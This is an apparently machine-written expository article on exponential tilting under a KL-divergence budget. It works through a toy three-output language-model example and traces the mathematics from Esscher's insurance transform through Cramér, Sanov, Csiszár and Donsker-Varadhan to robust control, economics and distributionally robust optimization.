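# Exponential tilting under a KL budget: worst-case reweighting of language model outputs, in attack and defence

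## Reweighting a distribution and measuring how far it has moved

Exponential tilting changes a probability distribution by multiplying each outcome's probability by the exponential of a score assigned to that outcome, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. This makes high-scoring outcomes more likely at the expense of low-scoring ones. The method dates from the insurance mathematics of the 1930s. It is now used throughout research on large language models, where researchers often need to work out how good or bad a model's outputs can get on average if they may shift only a little from what they are now.

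"A little" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence.

### A language model as a distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so a model and a prompt together fix a probability for every possible reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines a language model this way, as a probability measure on texts. Two people who type the same prompt can get different answers because their replies are independent draws from the same distribution.

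The distribution over replies is too large to write out as a list. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. Drawing a reply is easy, and so is computing the probability of a given reply, but summing over all replies is infeasible, which causes much of the practical difficulty with tilting.

The reference distribution p assigns probability p(y) to each output y, with the prompt omitted from the notation. As a simple example, suppose a model has three possible outputs: an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, an odd one with probability 0.09 and a rare one with probability 0.01.

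A score v(y) attaches a number to each output. It might be a reward from a human rater or a measure of harm. In Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, a study of people who copy a model by training on its outputs, the score is an output's value as training data. Give the three outputs the scores 0, 1 and 3, and think of them for now as degrees of harm. The average score is

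0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.12.

The rare output supplies a quarter of that average, although it appears only once in a hundred draws.

Reweighting means replacing p with another distribution q(y) = p(y) L(y) over the same outputs, where the likelihood ratio L(y) is never negative and averages to 1 under p. A ratio of 2 makes an output twice as common. If p(y) is zero, q(y) is zero too, so reweighting can promote or suppress existing outputs but cannot add new ones. Allouah and colleagues rely on this when they model someone training a copy, who can filter the collected outputs or favour some of them but has no other source of data.

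With no limit on q, the highest possible average is 3, reached by putting all the probability on the rare output. This maximum is easy to find but provides very little information.

### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence of q from p is

KL(q||p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, taken over draws from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

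The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* traces KL divergence to Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who wanted a way to tell statistical populations apart. If an observer is trying to tell whether outputs come from q or p, and they come from q, each output adds KL(q||p) on average to the observer's log-odds in favour of q. At 0.333 nats per output, ten outputs take the observer from even odds to about 28 to 1.

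If we add a fourth output that p never produces and q produces once in a thousand draws, its term in the sum is 0.001 × log(0.001/0), which makes the whole divergence infinite. No finite limit on KL(q||p) can therefore allow q to use that output, however rarely. Real language models give every token some positive probability unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones before drawing, so the divergence is usually finite, though it can be large. If q always produces a single output y, the divergence is log(1/p(y)) nats, or about 69 nats when p(y) is 10^-30.

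Swapping p and q can change the divergence from a small number to infinity. Deleting the rare output from the example and rescaling the other two gives q = (0.909, 0.091, 0). Then KL(q||p) is log(1/0.99), about 0.010 nats, but KL(p||q) is infinite because p still produces an output that q never does. A limit on KL(q||p) therefore lets q drop a rare output but not add one that p never produces. Under a limit on KL(p||q), q can add a new output at low probability but cannot drop any.

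With p fixed and q the distribution to choose, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls KL(p||q) the forward KL and KL(q||p) the reverse KL. When q comes from a family too simple to match p exactly, minimising the forward KL tends to spread q over everything p covers, while minimising the reverse KL often concentrates q on one part of p. Developers train language models on text by minimising the forward KL, with the training corpus standing in for p. Aboulalaâ points out that a model then receives an almost unlimited penalty for giving almost no probability to a passage in the corpus, but no comparable penalty for giving probability to text that the corpus lacks.

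The reverse direction, KL(q||p), suits this question because the reference distribution p is a model that somebody already trusts, or at least already has, and the concern is outputs that this model would hardly ever give. Allouah and colleagues choose it for that reason when they limit how far a model's owner may alter its outputs. The direction also affects the optimal distribution. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum separately for each direction on the same fine-tuning problem.

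### A budget or a penalty

For a fixed KL budget ρ, the worst-case question is which distribution q with KL(q||p) ≤ ρ has the highest average score, and what that average is.

maximise Σ q(y) v(y) subject to KL(q||p) ≤ ρ

The maximum is the worst-case expectation if the score v measures harm, and the best-case expectation if it measures reward. Replacing v with -v gives the lowest average instead. Statisticians use the same calculation to test their own conclusions. In *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026), p is a set of weights on possible parameter values, v is the loss from a decision, and the maximum is the highest expected loss the decision could have if the weights were somewhat off.

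A KL penalty can replace the hard limit. We then maximise the average score minus β times KL(q||p), where β is the penalty per nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard objective for fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning in this form, with p as the model before fine-tuning.

Whenever the KL budget is small enough to constrain the solution, some penalty weight on the KL divergence gives the same q, so people use the budget and penalty versions interchangeably. I would still distinguish them in practice.

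Doubling every score leaves the budgeted answer unchanged but moves the penalised answer further from p, because the gains double while the penalty for a given move stays the same. A penalty coefficient therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale of the scores, whereas a budget of 0.3 nats means the same thing in any problem.

Some papers combine or rearrange these versions. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both a budget and a penalty to reweight training examples toward those the model handles worst. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) sets a ceiling on average harm and finds the distribution closest to p that stays under it, which is again an exponential tilt.

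Allouah and colleagues apply their budgets to the KL divergence averaged over prompts, so a small budget does not guarantee a small change on every prompt. For example, an average of 0.03 nats would permit 0.3 nats on one prompt in ten and no change on the rest.

### The exponential tilt, worked through

The exponential tilt of p with strength η is

q(y) = p(y) exp(ηv(y)) / Z(η), where Z(η) = Σ p(y) exp(ηv(y)).

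Dividing by Z(η) makes the probabilities add up to one, and Λ(η) = log Z(η) is the log-partition function. A strength η of zero leaves p unchanged, a positive strength favours high scores, and a negative strength favours low ones. The tilt multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(η × the difference in their scores), so only differences between scores matter, and adding 10 to every score gives the same tilted distribution.

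With finitely many outputs and a budget small enough to bind, this tilt solves the worst-case question once η is set so that q uses up the budget exactly. With a penalty, η is simply 1/β. (The proof runs through the Donsker-Varadhan formula, an identity from 1975.)

Here is the three-output example at strength 1.

| Output | p | Score | p × exp(score) | Tilted probability | Log of tilted probability over p |
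|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9000 | 0.669 | -0.297 |
| Odd | 0.09 | 1 | 0.2446 | 0.182 | 0.703 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.2009 | 0.149 | 2.703 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.3455 | 1.000 | |

The fifth column is the fourth divided by 1.3455. The new average score is 0.1818 × 1 + 0.1493 × 3 = 0.630, about five times the old one. The KL divergence is the average of the last column under the tilted probabilities:

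0.669 × (-0.297) + 0.182 × 0.703 + 0.149 × 2.703 = -0.199 + 0.128 + 0.404 = 0.333 nats.

For a tilt, log(q/p) equals ηv - Λ(η), so the divergence can be computed more quickly as η times the new average score, minus Λ(η). With η = 1, the new average score is 0.630 and Λ(1) = log 1.3455 = 0.297, so the divergence is 0.630 - 0.297 = 0.333.

The tilt achieves a higher average score by raising the odd output as well as the rare one, because doubling the odd output's probability uses little of the KL budget. If q used the same 0.333 nats to raise only the rare output, shrinking the other two in proportion, the rare output would reach a probability of 0.169 rather than 0.149, but the average score would be only 0.583.

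At strength -1, the multiplied values are 0.9000, 0.0331 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.9336. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.964, 0.035 and 0.0005. The average score falls to 0.0355 × 1 + 0.00053 × 3 = 0.037. Since Λ(-1) = log 0.9336 = -0.069, the KL divergence is -0.037 + 0.069 = 0.032 nats.

| Strength | Ordinary | Odd | Rare | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
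| -1 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.0005 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.630 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.280 | 2.838 |

Tilting upward moves the distribution about ten times as far as tilting downward with equal strength. This follows from a lemma in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which shows that as the strength grows, the KL divergence rises at a rate equal to the strength times the variance of the score under the tilted distribution. Tilting upward makes the rare output more likely and raises that variance from 0.166 to 1.129 at strength 1. Tilting downward leaves almost only the ordinary answer and lowers the variance to 0.039 at strength -1.

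The defender and the adversary also reach their limits at different budgets. Always giving the ordinary answer, which removes the harm entirely, requires a KL divergence of log(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats. Always giving the rare answer requires log(1/0.01), or 4.605 nats. A defender of this toy model therefore gains nothing from a budget above 0.105 nats, while an adversary can keep increasing the harm up to 4.605 nats.

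An attacker, a defender and an evaluator looking for rare failures can all use the same formula. They differ in what they score, the sign of the tilt and the KL budget they allow.

Many users of language models have already applied a tilt by changing the temperature. A temperature of T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which Aboulalaâ classes as exponential tilting. The score is the token's own log-probability and the strength is 1/T - 1, so a temperature of 0.5 is a tilt of strength 1 toward tokens that were already likely.

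With three outputs, all of this can be calculated by hand. For two real language models, even the KL divergence can't be summed exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. Researchers instead draw texts from q and average the log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show how noisy this estimate can be in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. It can even be negative, though the true divergence never is. In the toy example at strength 1, an estimate from a single draw is negative two times in three, because q gives the ordinary answer that often and its log-ratio is -0.297. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position of a sampled text, instead of using only the token that was drawn. This gave the steadiest estimates of the methods they tried when they compared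 GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews.

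## From insurance mathematics to the Donsker-Varadhan formula, 1932 to 1975

Actuaries first used exponential tilting to estimate how likely an insurance company is to face an unusually large total of claims. Over the next four decades, mathematicians derived the same formula in statistics, information theory and the study of random processes. One short identity connects their results and proves that the tilt is optimal.

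### Large totals of insurance claims

An insurer needs to know the probability that a year's claims will add up to more than some large amount x. Before fast computers, actuaries had to approximate it. One method was the Edgeworth expansion, a bell curve plus correction terms, which works well for totals near the mean but badly for the very large totals that ruin insurers.

Esscher (1932), in *On the probability function in the collective theory of risk*, avoided the problem by changing the distribution. Kremer (1982), in *A Characterization of the Esscher-Transformation*, describes the method, which tilts the distribution of total claims until its mean equals x and then applies the expansion there, where it is accurate. The tilt multiplies every probability by a known factor, so the answer is easy to convert back. Actuaries still call the tilt the Esscher transform.

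The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, who worked on insurance all his life, turned this device into a general theorem. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, considered the sum of n independent claims with the same distribution. The central limit theorem describes deviations of order √n from the mean of such a sum. Cramér wanted the probability of much larger deviations, proportional to n, such as when the average claim over a year is well above its expected value.

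Let v be the size of a claim. If n claims add up to s, tilting the distribution of each claim with strength η multiplies the probability of that sequence of claims by exp(ηs - nΛ(η)). To return to the original distribution, we multiply by exp(-ηs + nΛ(η)). Cramér chose η so that the tilted mean m equalled the average of interest. Under the tilted distribution a total near nm is then quite ordinary, and the central limit theorem applies to it. The conversion factor at s = nm is exp(-nα), with

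α = ηm - Λ(η).

The probability that the average is at least m therefore falls exponentially in n at rate α, apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The rate α is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original. The argument requires the average of exp(ηv) to be finite for every η in some interval around zero, which mathematicians now call Cramér's condition.

In the earlier three-output model, the outputs have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores 0, 1 and 3, so the mean score is 0.12. The tilt of strength 1 lets us estimate the probability that 100 independent replies have an average score of at least 0.630. It has mean 0.630 and KL divergence 0.333, so the exponential factor is exp(-100 × 0.333), or about 3 × 10^-15. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the scores gives a rate of 0.784 instead of 0.333, and hence a factor of about 10^-34,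 which understates the probability by more than nineteen orders of magnitude.

Cramér credited Esscher with the transform. He also noted that Esscher had already proved a special case of the theorem, which Filip Lundberg had stated in the 1920s.

### The nearest distribution with a given average

Cramér's theorem concerns only the average. In *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*, Sanov (1957) dealt with the whole histogram. If we draw n outputs from p and record the fraction of draws that gave each one, these fractions should be close to p for large n. Sanov studied the probability that they match some other distribution q.

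For a finite number k of possible outputs, Landsman (2025), in *Entropy and Large Deviations*, bounds the probability of seeing the fractions q in n draws from p by counting sequences. Each sequence with fractions q has probability exp(-n(S(q) + KL(q||p))), where S(q) = -Σ q(y) log q(y) is the entropy of q. The number of such sequences is between exp(nS(q))/(n+1)^k and exp(nS(q)). Multiplying this number by the probability of each sequence cancels the entropy, so the probability of seeing the fractions q lies between exp(-n KL(q||p))/(n+1)^k and exp(-n KL(q||p)).

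For 100 draws from the toy model with fractions 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15, the bounds are about 3 × 10^-21 and 3 × 10^-15. The gap is wide, but the divisor grows only as a power of n, so the exponential dominates for large n. The probability that draws from p will look like draws from q therefore shrinks exponentially in n, at a rate given by the KL divergence. According to Touchette's literature guide *Large deviation theory* (2016), the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had found Sanov's main theorem 80 years before Sanov.

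Sanov's theorem gives another way to derive Cramér's. The number of histograms with an average score of 0.630 or more grows only as a power of n, while their probabilities differ by factors exponential in n. The histogram with the smallest KL divergence from p therefore sets the rate. We find it by minimising KL(q||p) over all q with the required average.

Solomon Kullback included the solution in his 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics*. Write "tilt" for the exponential tilt of p with strength η, and split the log-ratio of q to p into two parts:

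log(q/p) = log(q/tilt) + log(tilt/p).

The last part equals ηv - Λ(η) by the definition of the tilt. Averaging both sides over draws from q gives

KL(q||p) = KL(q||tilt) + η × (average score under q) - Λ(η).

The last two terms are the same for every distribution with the required average. These distributions differ only in KL(q||tilt), which is zero for the tilt itself and positive for everything else. So if some tilt has the required average, it is the nearest such distribution to p. *Large deviations* (2007), a set of Tel Aviv University lecture notes, uses this identity to derive Cramér's theorem from Sanov's. Kremer restated Kullback's result for actuaries because Esscher's transform, at first sight, "looks a little bit artificial".

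Suppose we reach the average of 0.630 by raising only the probability of the rare output and shrinking the other two in proportion. The resulting distribution q has probabilities 0.741, 0.074 and 0.185, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.382 nats. The tilted distribution has the same average with a divergence of 0.333 nats, and the difference of 0.049 is the divergence of q from the tilted distribution. So if 100 replies had an average score this high, the most likely mix would be about 67 ordinary answers, 18 odd ones and 15 rare ones, as in the tilted distribution.

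Kullback's argument starts from a tilt that has the required average. It does not settle whether a nearest distribution always exists, or whether it must be a tilt. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, answered both questions by treating KL divergence as if it were a squared distance. The nearest member of a set of distributions is then the projection of p onto that set, and the identity above becomes a version of Pythagoras' theorem. For every q with the required average,

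KL(q||p) = KL(q||tilt) + KL(tilt||p),

or 0.382 = 0.049 + 0.333 in the example.

Csiszár proved that a projection exists and is unique if the set is convex, contains at least one member at finite divergence from p, and is closed (a sequence of its members cannot converge to a distribution outside it). If finitely many required averages define the set, the projection must have the exponential form, except that it may give zero probability to some outputs. This exception matters when a required average is extreme. In the toy model, only the distribution that always gives the rare answer has an average score of exactly 3, and no tilt of finite strength removes the other two answers completely. Csiszár also showed by example that the Pythagorean equality can fail when there are infinitely many constraints.

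Statisticians often adjust a table of counts to match known row and column totals by alternately rescaling its rows and columns. Each rescaling is a projection, and Csiszár used this to prove that the procedure converges to the nearest table with the right totals, even when some cells are empty. He also pointed out a gap in an earlier published proof.

### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

Donsker and Varadhan published *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time* in the same year (1975). They studied averages of exponentials over long stretches of a Markov process, which is a random process whose next step depends on the past only through its present state. One example is the average of exp(total score) when the process collects a score as it moves. The mathematician Mark Kac, whom Touchette quotes, thought Donsker and Varadhan's work "the most interesting and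 novel development" in its field since the early 1950s.

Independent draws show the idea in its simplest form. Because the draws are independent, the average of exp(total score) over n draws from p is exactly exp(nΛ(1)). We can also compute it histogram by histogram. Draws with fractions q have a total score of n times the average score under q, and by Sanov's theorem they occur with probability of about exp(-n KL(q||p)). Their contribution is therefore about

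exp( n × (average score under q - KL(q||p)) ).

For large n the histogram with the largest exponent dominates, so Λ(1) equals the maximum, over all histograms, of the average score minus the KL divergence. In the toy model the typical histogram, p itself, contributes only exp(0.12n). Histograms near the tilt are exponentially rare, but their scores are so much higher that they contribute exp(0.297n).

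With a general positive strength η, the Donsker-Varadhan formula is

Λ(η)/η = max over q of { average score under q - KL(q||p)/η }.

For finitely many outputs, the proof takes only a few lines. If q uses an output that p never produces, KL(q||p) is infinite and q cannot be the maximum. For every other q, divide Kullback's identity by η and rearrange it:

average score under q - KL(q||p)/η = Λ(η)/η - KL(q||tilt)/η.

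The first term on the right, Λ(η)/η, does not depend on q. The second subtracts a positive multiple of KL(q||tilt), which is never negative and is zero only when q is the tilt. The tilt is therefore the unique maximizer of the left side, and the maximum is Λ(η)/η.

The proof relies on KL divergence never being negative, which follows from Jensen's inequality. Since -log is convex, the divergence, which is the average of -log(tilt/q) under q, is at least -log of the average of tilt/q. The average of tilt/q is at most 1, so the divergence is at least zero. Since -log is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only if tilt/q is constant, and the two distributions then coincide.

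Here is the identity at strength 1 for four choices of q in the toy model.

| Choice of q | Average score | KL(q\|\|p) | Average score minus KL(q\|\|p) | KL(q\|\|tilt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p unchanged | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.177 |
| Only the rare output raised | 0.630 | 0.382 | 0.248 | 0.049 |
| Always the rare output | 3.000 | 4.605 | -1.605 | 1.902 |
| The tilt | 0.630 | 0.333 | 0.297 | 0 |

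In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.297, which is Λ(1) = log 1.3455. For the tilt, both sides of the formula equal 0.297.

This also proves the earlier claim about KL penalties. If each nat costs β, the best q is the tilt of strength 1/β. For a negative strength -λ, dividing by a negative number turns the maximum into a minimum:

-Λ(-λ)/λ = min over q of { average score under q + KL(q||p)/λ }.

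At λ = 1 the toy model gives 0.037 + 0.032 = 0.069, which is indeed -Λ(-1).

Two quantities in the formula are also rules for setting insurance premiums. Kremer calls Λ(η)/η the exponential premium for a risk with claims v, and the mean of the tilted claims the Esscher premium. The KL divergence of the tilt is η times the amount by which the Esscher premium exceeds the exponential premium. In the example, the exponential premium is 0.297 and the Esscher premium is 0.630, so the difference is again 0.333.

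In physics, the score is minus the energy of a state and η is one over the temperature. The minimum form becomes the rule that free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) describes the Donsker-Varadhan formula as a generalisation of that rule.

The formula is older than its name. Landsman finds it in Josiah Willard Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics, in the physicists' version, which has no general reference distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) accordingly calls it the Gibbs variational principle, and uses Donsker and Varadhan's names only for the dual formula, which expresses KL divergence as a maximum over scores. Many other authors use "Donsker-Varadhan" for both.

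### Infinitely many outputs

With infinitely many outputs, the averages become infinite sums or integrals, which may not be finite. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the conditions. If the average of exp(ηv) under p is finite, the formula still holds with a supremum in place of the maximum. Some distributions then come as close to Λ(η)/η as we like, but perhaps none reaches it. If the average of |ηv| exp(ηv) under p is also finite, the tilt reaches it.

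A bounded score, such as a classifier's estimated probability that a reply is harmful, satisfies both conditions at every strength. Unbounded scores need checking because a heavy upper tail can make Λ(η) infinite for every positive η.

A normally distributed score is unbounded, but its Λ(η) is finite for every η. If the score has mean m and variance σ², then Λ(η) = ηm + η²σ²/2. Tilting moves the mean to m + ησ² and leaves the variance unchanged, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is η²σ²/2. Moving the mean by two standard deviations takes 2 nats, and moving it by four takes 8.

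*Information on trajectories* (2026) extends the formula to reference measures whose total mass is finite but not necessarily 1 and derives its results on random paths from that version.

### Derivatives of the log-partition function

Λ(η) holds more than the optimal value. Differentiating log Z(η) gives

Λ'(η) = Σ p(y) v(y) exp(ηv(y)) / Z(η),

which is the average score under the tilt. Differentiating again gives

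Λ''(η) = Σ p(y) v(y)² exp(ηv(y)) / Z(η) - Λ'(η)²,

the average squared score minus the square of the average, which is the variance of the score under the tilt. Cramér's paper already contains both results. Setting q equal to the tilt in Kullback's identity then gives the earlier shortcut for the KL divergence:

KL(tilt||p) = ηΛ'(η) - Λ(η).

With finitely many outputs these formulas hold at every strength. In general they hold wherever Λ is finite on both sides of η.

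A variance cannot be negative, so the average score never falls as η increases, and it rises unless every output that p can produce has the same score. With finitely many outputs, exactly one tilt gives each average strictly between the lowest and highest scores. The divergence, ηΛ'(η) - Λ(η), has derivative ηΛ''(η), which proves the earlier lemma on logit bias and shows that the divergence grows as η moves away from zero in either direction.

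When the strength η is small, the average score rises by about ησ², where σ² is now the variance of the score under p, and the KL divergence is about η²σ²/2. Halving a small η therefore halves the gain but cuts the divergence to a quarter, so the gain per nat is largest for small departures from p. In the toy model with η = 0.1, these approximations give a gain of 0.017 for 0.0008 nats, and the exact figures are 0.018 and 0.0009. As η goes to zero, Λ(η)/η approaches the average score under p, 0.12.

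Very large strengths push nearly all the probability onto the outputs with the highest score. Call that score M, and let P be the total probability p gives to outputs that have it. With finitely many outputs, Z(η) lies between P exp(ηM) and exp(ηM), so

M - log(1/P)/η ≤ Λ(η)/η ≤ M.

Hence Λ(η)/η approaches M. In the toy model, where M = 3, the ratio is 2.54 at strength 10 and 2.95 at strength 100. If several outputs tie for the highest score, they keep their relative probabilities from p, because the tilt multiplies them all by the same factor. The KL divergence levels off at log(1/P), which in the toy model is the adversary's limit of 4.605 nats. Similarly, as the strength goes to minus infinity, only the lowest-scoring outputs remain.

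Between these limits Λ(η)/η never decreases, because its derivative is the KL divergence of the tilt divided by η². For positive η it is a soft maximum, which goes from the average score to the highest score as η grows.

### KL divergence as a supremum over scores

The Donsker-Varadhan formula fixes a score and searches over distributions. The mirror formula fixes the distributions q and p and searches over scores f:

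KL(q||p) = sup over f of { average of f under q - log(average of exp(f) under p) }.

Kullback's identity also proves this. With f as the score and strength 1, the expression in braces equals KL(q||p) minus the divergence of q from the tilt of p by f. That divergence is never negative, so the expression never exceeds KL(q||p), and the two are equal when tilting p by f produces q. This happens when f is log(q/p) plus any constant.

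Any other score still gives a lower bound on the divergence. Let q be the toy model's tilt of strength 1, and let f be 3 for the rare output and 0 for the others. The average of f under q is 0.448, and the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under p is 0.175. The bound is the difference, 0.273 nats, while the true divergence is 0.333 nats. Unlike the original score, f does not reflect the change in the odd output's probability.

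*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) proves the mirror formula for mutual information, which is the KL divergence of two quantities' joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent.

The best score, log(q/p), may be unbounded, or minus infinity where q is zero. *Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition* (Léonard, 2011) shows that bounded scores are enough to give the right supremum, even if no bounded score attains it. If q gives positive probability to outputs that p never produces, the supremum is infinite, as is KL(q‖p), because a score that is large only on those outputs raises the first term without affecting the second.

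The two formulas are related by convex duality. A convex curve bends upward, so it lies above all its tangent lines and touches each of them. We can therefore describe it by its tangents instead of its points. For a fixed score v, the graph of Λ(η) against η is such a curve. In the toy model, its tangent at η = 1 passes through the height 0.297 and has slope 0.630, the tilted average. This tangent meets the vertical axis at 0.297 - 0.630 = -0.333, which is minus the KL divergence. In general, a tangent's slope is an average score, and its intercept is minus the smallest KL divergence needed to reach that average.

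The two Donsker-Varadhan formulas do the same for every score at once. For each distribution q, the average score under q minus KL(q||p) is an affine function of the score, so its graph is flat like a plane. One formula gives the log-partition function as the highest of these planes at each score, and the other recovers KL(q||p) from the log-partition function. The average score under q is at most (KL(q||p) + Λ(η))/η for any positive η, so a limit on KL divergence also limits how far reweighting can move the average.

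## An adversary with a KL budget: robust control, economics and finance, 1990s to 2013

In the 1990s, control engineers began to use limits on KL divergence to design controllers that still work when their model is somewhat wrong. They imagined an adversary that picks the worst distribution within a KL budget, and looked for the controller that performs best against it. Economists, financial mathematicians and operations researchers adopted the same adversary but let it change different things.

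### Noise with an unknown distribution

The standard problem of stochastic control, known as LQG control, has a linear system, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Engineers can solve it exactly if they have the right noise distribution. In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (1997) let an adversary choose the noise distribution, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the nominal one. They worked out the worst-case cost of a given controller, and then the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. In the journal version (2000), they present the KL limit as an extension of an older limit on the total energy of a disturbance.

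Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, explains how changing the noise can represent the errors that engineers worry about, such as a stray capacitance missing from the equations of a circuit. The missing component feeds an extra signal into the system, which acts like a shift in the mean of the noise. For Gaussian noise of unit variance, the KL divergence of such a shift is half its squared length, so a limit on the signal's energy is also a KL limit. A missing component may react more strongly when the system moves more, so Petersen lets the budget vary, setting it to the average under q of a quantity F that grows with the system's activity.

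With the cost J as the score and a penalty of β per nat, the adversary maximises the average of J + βF minus β times the KL divergence. The worst noise distribution is the nominal one tilted by exp(J/β + F), which makes noise more likely if it raises J or enlarges the budget. The engineer then minimises an average of exponentials. This problem has been known since the 1970s as risk-sensitive control, so the engineer can use existing methods to solve it.

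### A decision-maker who distrusts the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied this adversary to decisions made by people and central banks. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) describe a decision-maker who has one model of the economy and suspects that it is slightly wrong in some unknown way. An imaginary opponent replaces the model with a nearby one to lower the decision-maker's utility. The opponent's malevolence is only a "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules".

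The score here is minus the utility, so the tilt weights each possible future by exp(-utility/β) and makes bad futures more likely. Hansen and colleagues model the economy in continuous time as a diffusion, which has a predictable drift and random fluctuations whose size is the volatility. The KL limit lets the opponent change the drift but not the volatility. An observer could compute the volatility exactly from even a short stretch of the path, so any change to it would make the KL divergence infinite.

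Suppose the state has volatility s, and let V' be the rate at which the decision-maker's future utility rises with the state. If the opponent shifts the mean of the standardised noise by h, the KL divergence accumulates at a rate of h²/2. The opponent therefore minimises

hsV' + βh²/2,

which gives h = -sV'/β and a loss of s²V'²/(2β). The shift is largest where utility is most sensitive to the state.

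A decision-maker who fully trusted the model but disliked risk more would subtract exactly the same loss, so an observer cannot distinguish fear of a wrong model from extra risk aversion by behaviour alone. This matters for asset prices because standard models need very high risk aversion to explain the premiums investors demand on risky assets. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes work by Barillas and colleagues in which a modest amount of doubt about the model has the same effect as that high risk aversion.

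### The highest average within a budget

The penalised adversary's best choice follows directly from the Donsker-Varadhan formula. For a fixed budget ρ, the corresponding result is

highest average score with KL(q||p) ≤ ρ = min over η > 0 of (ρ + Λ(η))/η.

The formula turns a maximisation over all distributions into a minimisation over one number. Hu and Hong (2013) prove it in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* for general distributions, discrete or continuous, as long as Λ(η) is finite for some positive η. A shorter proof works when there are finitely many outputs and the budget is small enough to bind.

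We attach a multiplier β to the limit and form the Lagrangian

average score under q - β(KL(q||p) - ρ).

For any q within the budget, the bracketed term is at most zero, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the average score. Its maximum over all q is therefore an upper bound on the worst case. With η = 1/β, the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives this maximum as Λ(η)/η + ρ/η. Every positive η gives a valid bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one.

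Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the worst case. To prove it, we differentiate the bound with respect to η:

(ηΛ'(η) - Λ(η) - ρ)/η² = (KL(tilt||p) - ρ)/η².

As η increases, the bound falls while KL(tilt||p) is below the budget ρ and rises once the KL exceeds ρ. The KL rises continuously from zero at η = 0 towards log(1/P), where P is the probability under p of the highest-scoring outputs. If ρ lies strictly between these two values, the KL equals ρ at exactly one η. There, ρ = ηΛ'(η) - Λ(η), so the bound equals Λ'(η), the tilt's average score. The tilt is within the budget and reaches the bound, so no other distribution within the budget has a higher average score.

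In the example with scores 0, 1 and 3, a budget of 0.333 nats gives these bounds:

| Strength η | Λ(η) | Upper bound (0.333 + Λ(η))/η | KL divergence of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.844 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.191 | 0.655 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.630 | 0.333 |
| 1.25 | 0.494 | 0.662 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 1.723 | 1.028 | 2.838 |

The bound is lowest at η = 1, where it equals 0.630, the average score under the tilt of strength 1. The bound is fairly flat there, and a strength of 0.8 raises it by only 0.025. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, rely on this flatness to train robots. Solving for η at each step would be too slow, so they use a neural network to estimate it. They show that a small error in η changes the computed value only by an amount on the order of the square of that error.

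The multiplier β = 1/η is also the rate at which the worst case grows with the budget. At a budget of 0.333 nats, adding 0.01 nats raises the worst case by about 0.01. At a budget of 0.01 nats, where η is 0.289, the worst case initially grows 3.5 times as fast.

Hu and Hong used the dual formula to choose a decision x, such as a portfolio, whose loss depends on uncertain quantities like future returns. Their adversary may replace the fitted distribution of those quantities with any other inside the KL budget. The dual lets one minimise (ρ + Λ(η))/η over x and η together instead of solving the adversary's problem separately for each candidate x. If the loss is convex in x, this is a single convex problem. When Λ has no closed form, one can estimate it from samples of the fitted distribution. The worst-case distribution is a tilt of the fitted one and so has the same support, whereas in many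 other robust methods it is concentrated on a few points.

### Where a penalty and a budget differ

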